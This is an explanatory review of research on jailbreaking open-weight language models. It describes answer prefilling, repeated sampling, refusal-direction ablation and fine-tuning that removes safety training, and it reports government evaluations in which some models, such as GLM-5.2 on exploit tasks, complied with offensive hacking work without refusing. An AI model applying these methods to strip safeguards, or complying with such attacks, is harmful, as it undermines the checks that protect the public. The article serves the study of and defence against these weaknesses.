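# Why unfiltered open-weight models are easier to jailbreak: evidence on safety fine-tuning removal and prompted misuse

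## What open-weight models are and which protections they lack

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Well-known open-weight language models include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps its weights private, and users can reach the model only through a hosted service. Publishing the weights lets researchers examine a model closely and lets companies adapt it to their own work without sending sensitive data to anyone else. It also gives every user the means to undo the safety measures the developer built in.

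The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 independent experts guided, concludes that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that misuse is harder to monitor. It adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so its concern is with highly motivated malicious users. How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably appear in an open-weight one within about a year.

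### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model is a large network of simple connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion parameters, takes up roughly 61 gigabytes as a download, and fits on one data-centre graphics chip. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

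Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, which learns to predict what comes next as an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each error. Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned chemistry, programming and whatever else the text contained, including the dangerous parts, but it does not consistently answer questions or decline them. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since either is a plausible continuation.

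Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Instruction training teaches it to do what users ask, using examples of requests with good answers and often human ratings of the model's own replies. Safety fine-tuning uses similar methods to teach it to decline harmful requests. Both adjust the same weights that pretraining set. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency spread through the weights, not a separate component that a developer could lock before release, and anyone who has the weights can train it away.

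### Protections in the model and protections around it

A model is only one part of the product that most people use, and developers can build protections into the model or into the rest of the product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. The main one is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with material on biological and other weapons. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters that block harmful requests or replies, monitoring of accounts for signs of misuse, and account bans.

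Downloading an open-weight model provides its weights but no binding system-level safeguards. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running the model can trivially switch the filter off. OpenAI tells businesses that build on gpt-oss that in some settings they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections of its hosted products. A careful business will add these safeguards, but someone who wants to use the model for harm will not.

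Model-level safeguards still work when a model is first downloaded, but they are not permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make harmful retraining burdensome. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, rates careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. This is plausible because an attacker has to supply any knowledge the model lacks, which is harder than suppressing its habit of refusing.

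### What "unfiltered" can mean

The word "unfiltered" covers models in three different conditions. One is a safety-trained model that someone runs without filters, such as an unaltered copy of gpt-oss on a private computer. Even without this outer layer of protection, the model will still decline many harmful requests.

"Unfiltered" can also mean a base model, which never had safety training. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 base models gave harmful answers to a large share of dangerous requests when the researchers asked repeatedly, without using any jailbreak technique.

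"Unfiltered" can also mean a model whose refusals somebody has removed, either by further training or by refusal ablation (popularly called abliteration), which suppresses the internal signal behind refusals. Such a model keeps its instruction training, so it can answer harmful requests as readily as ordinary ones.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, so strictly speaking, only a safety-trained model can be jailbroken. A base model, or one whose safety training has been removed, has little or no refusal to get around, so the user can just ask. A study reporting that an "uncensored" model complied with nearly every request has therefore measured how well the removal worked, not how easily the original model can be jailbroken.

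Removing a model's refusals takes some technical knowledge, but downloading a copy from which someone else has removed them takes very little, so the skill required is less of a barrier to misuse. Casper and colleagues report that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Struppek and colleagues used a publicly available altered model to produce material for their tests, and noted that this spares an attacker the work of altering one.

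### Levels of access

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) sorts models into seven levels of openness, from fully closed to fully open, according to what the developer releases. For studying misuse, it helps to sort them by what the user can do.

| Level of access | What the user gains | Developer's protections still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered chat service | The wording of each message | Learned refusal, filters, account monitoring, the service's own instructions to the model |
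| Hosted programming interface | Standing instructions to the model, automated requests, some settings | Learned refusal, filters, account monitoring |
| Self-hosted prompting | Unlimited attempts, every setting, no observer | Learned refusal and gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Control over the start of the reply | The model's opening words | Whatever refusal can still appear after a compliant opening |
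| Control over the weights | The model itself | Gaps in the model's knowledge, until someone fills them |

Anyone who downloads a model has everything in the bottom three rows at once. The rows are separate because they take different amounts of effort and experiments usually test them one at a time.

In answer prefilling, the user writes the start of the model's reply. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the request *x* and the tokens so far. In the notation of Struppek and colleagues, the next token *y*ₜ comes from *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎). A user who runs the model can write the first *k* tokens, *ŷ*₁…*ŷ*ₖ, and the model then continues from *P*(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *ŷ*₁…*ŷ*ₖ). Safety training mostly makes refusal likely at the very start of a reply, so a reply that has already begun to comply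 tends to continue. The user changes no weights and needs no knowledge of machine learning.

The developer of a hosted model decides which features users can access and can remove them later, but it cannot remove features from a copy on someone else's machine. The release notes on Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, does not accept prefilled replies. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a user changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes biology and cybersecurity classifiers around that model. When the system declines a request, the response names the policy area.

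The table simplifies the market. Some developers sell fine-tuning through a hosted interface, which gives customers limited control over the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the experiments on harmful fine-tuning used such interfaces. The developer of a hosted model can still inspect the training data and close the customer's account.

### Four claims inside "easier to jailbreak"

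Casper and colleagues state that jailbreaks can work on both open and closed models, so any difference in vulnerability is one of degree. The statement that open-weight models are easier to jailbreak combines at least four separate claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

One claim is that open-weight models are easier to jailbreak because they lack filters, which are separate from the model itself. Researchers can isolate the effect of filters by sending the same requests to the same model with and without them. If filters explained the whole difference, a downloaded model would be no easier to jailbreak than a hosted model with its filters turned off.

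Users also have more ways to get around an open-weight model's refusals. They can prefill its replies, change its weights, or simply repeat a request many times, which a hosted service can notice. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. The paper also tested repetition on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that is now several years old. The model refused all 50 harmful requests when asked once. Nguyen and colleagues then collected 100 replies to each request, using the original wording and an ordinary setting. For half of the requests, an automated evaluator judged the selected reply harmful.

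How well a model is trained to refuse depends on its developer, not on whether its weights are open. Struppek and colleagues put 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, to a range of open-weight models, up to 115 times each and without prefilling. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, while Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next refused far more reliably. But with the most effective kind of prefilling, the success rate against Kimi-K2-Thinking rose above 90%. A model can therefore be well trained to refuse and still leave attackers many options, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

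Developers also differ in what they disclose about safety work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten widely adopted open-weight models or model families. For gpt-oss, they found a dedicated paper on how the model behaves after tampering, but no mention of training it to resist tampering.

This claim is easy to confuse with the absence of filters. Suppose a researcher sends the same prompts to a closed model through its hosted interface and to an open model on a rented machine, and the closed model complies less often. The cause could be better refusal training or a filter that the researcher never sees.

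The remaining claim is that nobody can monitor, patch or recall the model. Test prompts cannot measure this, because it concerns how long a weakness lasts after someone finds it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI acknowledged when it released the model that determined attackers could retrain it, and that the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues describe in the International AI Safety Report as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Deletion does not stop a motivated user who finds a copy elsewhere.

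### How researchers score harmful compliance

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to bypass the safeguards works. It also depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed and what they counted as success, so it can't be calculated from the refusal rate alone.

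Many early studies counted any reply that contained no refusal phrase. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how badly this can mislead. Human raters judged 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1 for how far the jailbreak had succeeded, and the search for refusal phrases overstated the average by 0.48. The authors proposed a score that also looks at the content of the reply:

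score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An evaluator model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the method rescales both ratings to a scale of 0 to 1. A reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees to help but says nothing specific or convincing. In the comparison with human raters, this method was off by only 0.01 on average.

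The choice of measure can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but in only 4 (2.7%) by StrongREJECT criteria. They read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 2.7% is uncertain because their evaluator was not the one that Souly and colleagues had checked against human judgement, but replies that only translate the request are clearly useless.

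To give a harmful answer, a model must both comply with the request and be able to answer it, and some jailbreaks increase compliance but reduce ability. Souly and colleagues isolated the effect on ability by running 37 jailbreaks on an open-weight model that already lacked its safety training, so only the quality of its answers could vary. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to make this model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported that jailbreaks reduced usefulness by up to 91%, and that the losses were no smaller in more capable models.

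Some newer models keep most of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and measured accuracy on biology and general science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. All five models are closed. It is reasonable to guess that open-weight models of similar strength would keep as much of their ability, but the experiment did not test this. A user who has removed a model's refusals can ask in plain words and avoid the loss caused by an elaborate prompt, though changing the weights can also reduce the model's ability.

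## Theory: why learned refusals are easy to get around

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why users can easily get safety-trained models to comply with harmful requests. Safety training may change little beyond the opening words of a reply. It may leave dangerous abilities intact and add only a superficial tendency to refuse. Or it may make harmful replies rare but not impossible, so a suitable prompt can still produce them. These explanations are compatible, and all concern the model's weights rather than the filters around them. Most of the original evidence comes from models released in 2023 and early 2024, such as Meta's Llama 2. Later work has confirmed parts of it and complicated others.

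### Safety training mostly changes the opening words

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to a small Llama 2 chat model, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the effect of such openings alone on base models. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

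A base model has seen a great deal of text in which an apology leads to reasons for not helping. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to start with the apology. To check whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its own base model, one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. At position *k* of a reply it is

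*D*ₖ = Σᵥ *T*(*v*) × log [*T*(*v*) / *B*(*v*)]

Here *T*(*v*) is the probability that the safety-trained model assigns to *v* as the next token, given the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the reply. *B*(*v*) is the base model's probability for the same token. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the two models make identical predictions, *D*ₖ is zero. The researchers measured *D*ₖ along harmful answers to the 330 instructions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer had started, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

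To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request 1% of the time and, once it has started, gives a harmful answer 95% of the time. A user who just asks gets a harmful answer with probability 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95%. A user who can write the compliant opening skips the first step, which raises the probability to 95%. If the developer then makes compliant starts ten times rarer, the probability drops to 0.095% for the user who just asks but stays at 95% for the user who writes the opening. An ordinary safety test uses only direct requests, so it would measure only the first probability and show a big improvement.

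Answer prefilling exploits this weakness. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. The same weakness helps explain why repeating a request works, because eventually a reply happens to begin as a harmful answer instead of a refusal.

Safety training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example refusals do not begin them with half a harmful answer. Developers can instead reward or penalise the model's own replies, but a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never gives them a harmful opening to penalise.

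Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a more basic reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training adjusts the weights most where the model predicts poorly. After "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. They prove that if the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position, which drives the weight changes, is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant. At a probability of 0.9998, that limit is a fiftieth of *C*. The effect is weaker in real models. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1, where the limit is too loose to guarantee anything. They present the measurement as support for a softer version of the theorem's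 assumption.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason for the same pattern: early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive feedback from errors throughout the reply.

The simple picture fits newer models less well than it fit Llama 2. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that one generic opening raised harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 8B only from 13% to 20%, while suppressing the model's refusal signal raised it to 85%. The comparison favors the second method, which counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants worked. Struppek and colleagues tested more than 20 kinds of prefilling and found that some large reasoning models partly resisted generic openings but remained vulnerable to ones tailored to the model. The invented example leaves out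 this resistance, since its 95% figure is based on the assumption that the user's opening leads into a harmful answer as smoothly as one the model would have produced itself.

Lyu and colleagues showed that a reply can also turn harmful later, even after a long stretch of refusal, so a model needs to be able to recover at any point. Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) both describe training whose effect reaches well past the first few tokens. But *ShallowDefend* still describes current safety training in general as shallow.

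### Fine-tuning as a wrapper around existing abilities

Even if refusal training affected every word of a reply, the model might still be able to give the harmful answer. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning adds a "wrapper", a small change that redirects an ability without removing it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, ran their main experiments on models simple enough that they knew exactly what each had learned. They trained a small network to count how often certain letters appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only one of them, using data in which a shortcut based on the old count also gave the right answer. The network appeared to lose its earlier skill, but much of it came back when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons (the simple units of the network). They could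 also read the old count from the network's intermediate results, so the network was still computing it.

The same team ran a more realistic test on small models that write children's stories. They trained models to include features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. After one form of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories contained a twist, the same share as for a comparison model whose training data had no twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the comparison model's. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. The first model relearned faster because fine-tuning had left most of the ability in place. The comparison model caught up by 3,000 steps, so a model can still learn an ability it never had, but it takes longer.

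Counting letters and writing plot twists are very different from refusing to help with a weapon, and these models were tiny even by the standards of 2023. The result also depended on making small adjustments at each step of fine-tuning. Larger adjustments sometimes did change the original skill. A developer could in principle fine-tune hard enough to damage a dangerous ability, but this could also damage useful abilities that overlap with it.

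*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still argues that safety training makes a model less likely to use a harmful ability without removing the ability. Part of its case rests on studies of reasoning, which found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly changes how often models use skills they acquired in pretraining. Those studies didn't test refusal directly, so they support the argument only by analogy. Stronger evidence is that a little retraining quickly undoes refusals in full-sized models, whereas an attacker would have to teach the knowledge again if refusal training had erased it.

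### Refusal as a direction in the model's internal activity

The wrapper idea doesn't specify what the refusal wrapper looks like inside a large model. As a language model processes a token, each layer of the network updates a list of numbers, often several thousand, that holds the intermediate results. Researchers treat this list, the model's current state, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers. To calculate how strongly the state matches the pattern, researchers multiply each number in the state by the corresponding number in the pattern and add the results. With only two numbers, a state of (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a state of (4, −3) scores 0. In real models, researchers have found directions that correspond to a text's language, sentiment and topic.

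Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction for refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and found one in each. When they suppressed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions, which shows that refusal depends on the direction. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless instructions, so the direction is also enough to cause refusal. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The models' general ability changed little, which fits the wrapper account.

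This discovery matters more for open-weight models because their users can do more than supply text, which is all a hosted service allows. Someone who runs the model can alter its internal activity directly, or change the weights so that the model no longer produces the signal. A change to the weights applies to every later request, however plainly worded, and to every copy of the altered file.

A prompt can sometimes weaken the same signal without changing the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues found that a string of text that defeated refusals in a small Qwen model pushed the refusal signal down to about the level of harmless requests. They tested only one string on one model, but the result suggests that some jailbreaks and some weight changes exploit the same mechanism. With a prompt, though, the attacker has to find text that produces the effect.

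The 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, and Arditi and colleagues warned that larger or proprietary models might differ. They also said that the meaning of the direction was unclear, since it could stand for "harm" or "danger" as easily as for refusal. Later studies have shown that "a single direction" was too simple:

- Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. They also found whole "cones" of them, in which any mixture of a few basic directions works.
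- Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B each kind had its own direction. Most pairs had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated.
- Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the second while the first remains active.

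Refusal has a more complex internal structure than Arditi and colleagues described, but this doesn't make a downloaded model much safer, because one crude intervention can still disable the refusals that matter for misuse. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, while 30% to 50% of the refusals for other reasons, such as a question that lacked necessary details, remained. Strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, with little difference between directions.

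Models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which also helps explain why prefilling works. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful reply went on, the model's internal activity at certain marker tokens distinguished it more and more clearly from a harmless one. *HARC* (2026) found that in two of the three jailbreaks it examined, the signals for harm and refusal both came back strongly during the reply, but too late to change its course. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried boosting the harm signal in models under a prefilling attack, at several layers and strengths, and found no setting that restored refusal selectively. So the models often detect the harm but don't stop, and researchers do not yet know how to make detection reliably lead to stopping.

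### How a prompt can revive rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approached the problem mathematically, without looking inside the model. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here *P*₋ is the badly behaved source and α is its share before the user has written anything. Safety training makes α small. A prompt changes the balance, because text that is more typical of the bad source makes that source a better explanation of what has appeared so far. After a prompt *s*, the odds of the bad source against the good one are

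[α / (1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)]

The theorem needs two further assumptions. The sources must stay distinguishable: however long the text already is, another sentence drawn from the bad source must on average favour that source by more than a fixed amount β. And the bad source must go on behaving badly after any prompt. If both hold, then for any α above zero some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad source. The length that suffices is

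(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where ε is how close to the bad source's behaviour the model must come. The important feature is the logarithm, because it means that making bad behaviour far rarer adds little to the length of the prompt.

If the prior odds of the bad source are one in a million, and each token of the prompt adds 0.5 nats (natural-log units) of evidence for it, then each token multiplies the odds by about 1.65. About 28 tokens bring the odds to even, since ln(1,000,000) / 0.5 ≈ 27.6. Ten more tokens take the bad source's share above 99%. If the developer makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the user needs only about 14 extra tokens.

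The theorem is stated in terms of sentences, not tokens. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and log 1/α at 18 to 30. If a sentence has about 20 tokens, the invented figure of 0.5 nats per token equals about 10 nats per sentence, which is within the estimated range for β.

They also tested the prediction on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Since nobody can extract the "bad source" from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used text from the copy as prompts for the original. Their fitted values implied that a prompt of about three sentences would change the model's behaviour, which was close to the length it took. Adding the model's default safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. The behaviours were mild, such as a lack of agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and Llama 2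 is now an old model. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a real network, but it is weak evidence of how long a prompt would have to be to make a current model explain how to build a weapon.

The assumptions may also fail in other ways. If extra text gradually stops favouring the bad source, the theorem no longer guarantees that a short prompt of logarithmic length is enough. The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, while a useful harmful answer usually runs to many. Finally, it concerns a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. If a model had a small chance of producing confident instructions with the chemistry wrong, a longer prompt would only make those wrong instructions more likely. The theorem is therefore least informative where a developer has kept the dangerous knowledge out of pretraining.

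One of the paper's less certain findings, and a more worrying one for developers, is that β was about five times as high in the safety-trained version of a Llama 2 model as in the base model. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out. By the formula's main term, a fivefold rise in β would cancel a fall in the prior odds from one in a hundred to one in ten billion. Wolf and colleagues offer this effect of safety training as a conjecture, and two behaviours in one family of models are not enough to establish it. The more recent *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead examines how much any training method could improve a given base model by a given measure of good behaviour.

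### What the theories predict for open and closed models

These theories apply equally to open-weight models and to closed models trained in the usual way. Both should have shallow refusals, intact dangerous abilities and recoverable rare behaviours to the same degree. But the theories predict that users can exploit more of these weaknesses when the weights are public.

For prefilling, the difference between open and closed models depends on what the hosted service allows. When Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024, Anthropic let users prefill Claude's replies, so they had the same option as people using a downloaded model. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from newer models. Without prefilling, users of a hosted service can still try to get a compliant opening through the prompt, but they cannot force one.

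The wrapper and refusal-direction accounts imply a sharper divide between open-weight and closed models, because fully exploiting either weakness requires control of the model's weights or internal activity. Users of a hosted service have neither, except through any fine-tuning the service sells. These accounts also suggest that better refusal training will protect an open-weight model less than a closed one. Training that shapes more than the first few words of a reply should make prefilling harder, but anyone who downloads the model can still remove that protection. Qi and colleagues found that their version of this training remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

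Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to open and closed models alike, and their extensions of it show that some of a host's options achieve little. If the host generates *n* replies and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the sufficient prompt grows by (log *n*)/β, which is about nine tokens for 100 replies and β = 0.5 nats per token. Standing safety instructions do more, because the prompt length guaranteed to suffice then grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the user also has to add text to outweigh the model's refusals. A host can also cap prompt length. Someone who runs the model at home can remove the instructions and the cap, and can use a retrained copy of the same model to write the prompts, much as Wolf and colleagues did.

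Together, these theories predict that an open and a closed model with similar safety training should comply about equally often when given identical prompts with no filter. The open model should comply more often when the user can write the start of the reply or change the weights. If experiments found a large gap with prompts alone, these theories would not explain it.

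## Comparative tests: the same harmful requests put to open and closed models

Several research teams have roughly tested the prediction that open and closed models comply equally often by sending both the same harmful requests. Some found that the open-weight models complied far more often. But hardly any of these tests compared models with similar training, and some left the closed models' filters on. Differences in training or filtering could therefore explain the gap, and publishing the weights may not have contributed to it.

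### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, finished testing it on 8 July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, in overall ability, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability.

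CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and other Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, as a private user would. It tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus (4.6, 4.7 and 4.8) through hosted services, with the filters the public gets. Every model kept its refusal training. The comparison shows what users would encounter in practice, but it does not isolate how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

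In one test, CAISI gave models 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, on subjects such as planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because security professionals do much of the same work legitimately. CAISI sent the requests plainly and then with jailbreaks. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective one, much as an attacker would keep whichever worked. It used grading models to judge whether each reply fully complied. It also counted how many relevant keywords each reply contained, since a model can agree to help but give little useful information.

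GLM-5.2 fully complied with few of these requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its replies less detailed, which fits what Souly and colleagues found in older models. But the sample is small, so a model that complied with none of 30 requests could still comply with nearly 10% of similar ones. At a true compliance rate of 9.5%, it would comply with none of the 30 about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test can show that a model refuses most requests of this kind, but it can't reliably rank two models that both rarely comply.

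GLM-5.2 did worse on a private set of sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them than the US models, and in more detail, both with and without a jailbreak, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. Jailbreaks again often made its replies less detailed. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted the same as a correct one.

The clearest failure came when GLM-5.2 worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps. CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built around flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can on the flaw. CAISI counted the messages before the model refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300, and found that GLM-5.2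 never refused.

These tasks name no victim or criminal purpose, and security researchers write such attacks to test software. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when the request isn't openly malicious. This makes the result on the 30 cyber requests less reassuring, because those requests stated their purpose and so were easy to recognise. A real attacker can leave the purpose out, which takes no jailbreak or technical skill.

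Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 behaved the same way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The two institutes released their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot had planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes did not need to tamper with the model, so the behaviour came from the model as Moonshot had built it.

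### Why CAISI calls the results a lower bound

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because it tested prompts alone. Someone who has the weights can use every prompt that CAISI used, and can also write the start of the reply or remove the model's refusals. If *S* stands for the success rate of the best attack of each kind, the rate available to this user is

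*S*(self-hosted) = max[*S*(prompts), *S*(prefilling), *S*(tampering)] ≥ *S*(prompts)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best prompt succeeds 5% of the time, prefilling 40% and tampering 95%. A test that uses only prompts would give a score of 5%, even though a determined user could succeed 95% of the time. A high score on such a test is therefore strong evidence that a model is easy to misuse, but we can't infer much from a low score about how often a user willing to go beyond prompts would succeed. GLM-5.2's record on the ExploitBench tasks is informative because the model complied without any tampering.

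The closed models' scores are also lower bounds, since there may be a better jailbreak than the 30 that CAISI tried. But users of a hosted model are mostly limited to the first term in the formula, and the host can block new jailbreaks when it notices them. The open models' scores therefore leave much more risk unmeasured. CAISI didn't estimate how much more, because it tested no version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. The later case study of GLM-5.3 compares levels of access directly.

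### CAISI's earlier test of DeepSeek models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison that found a much larger gap. It tested three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

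One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so this result may not be strong evidence against open-weight models. CAISI's summary does not identify the models behind the 8% figure. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, a trade-press account, gives a range of 5% to 12% for the US models and 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's. If CAISI included gpt-oss in the 8% figure, an open-weight model was among those that rarely complied, and the gap was between developers, not between open and closed models. If CAISI left it out, the comparison provides no evidence about gpt-oss.

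It is also hard to tell how much filters affected the results. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of through vendors' services. This can be true only of the open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. CAISI must have used hosted versions of those two, and its summary does not state whether their filters were active.

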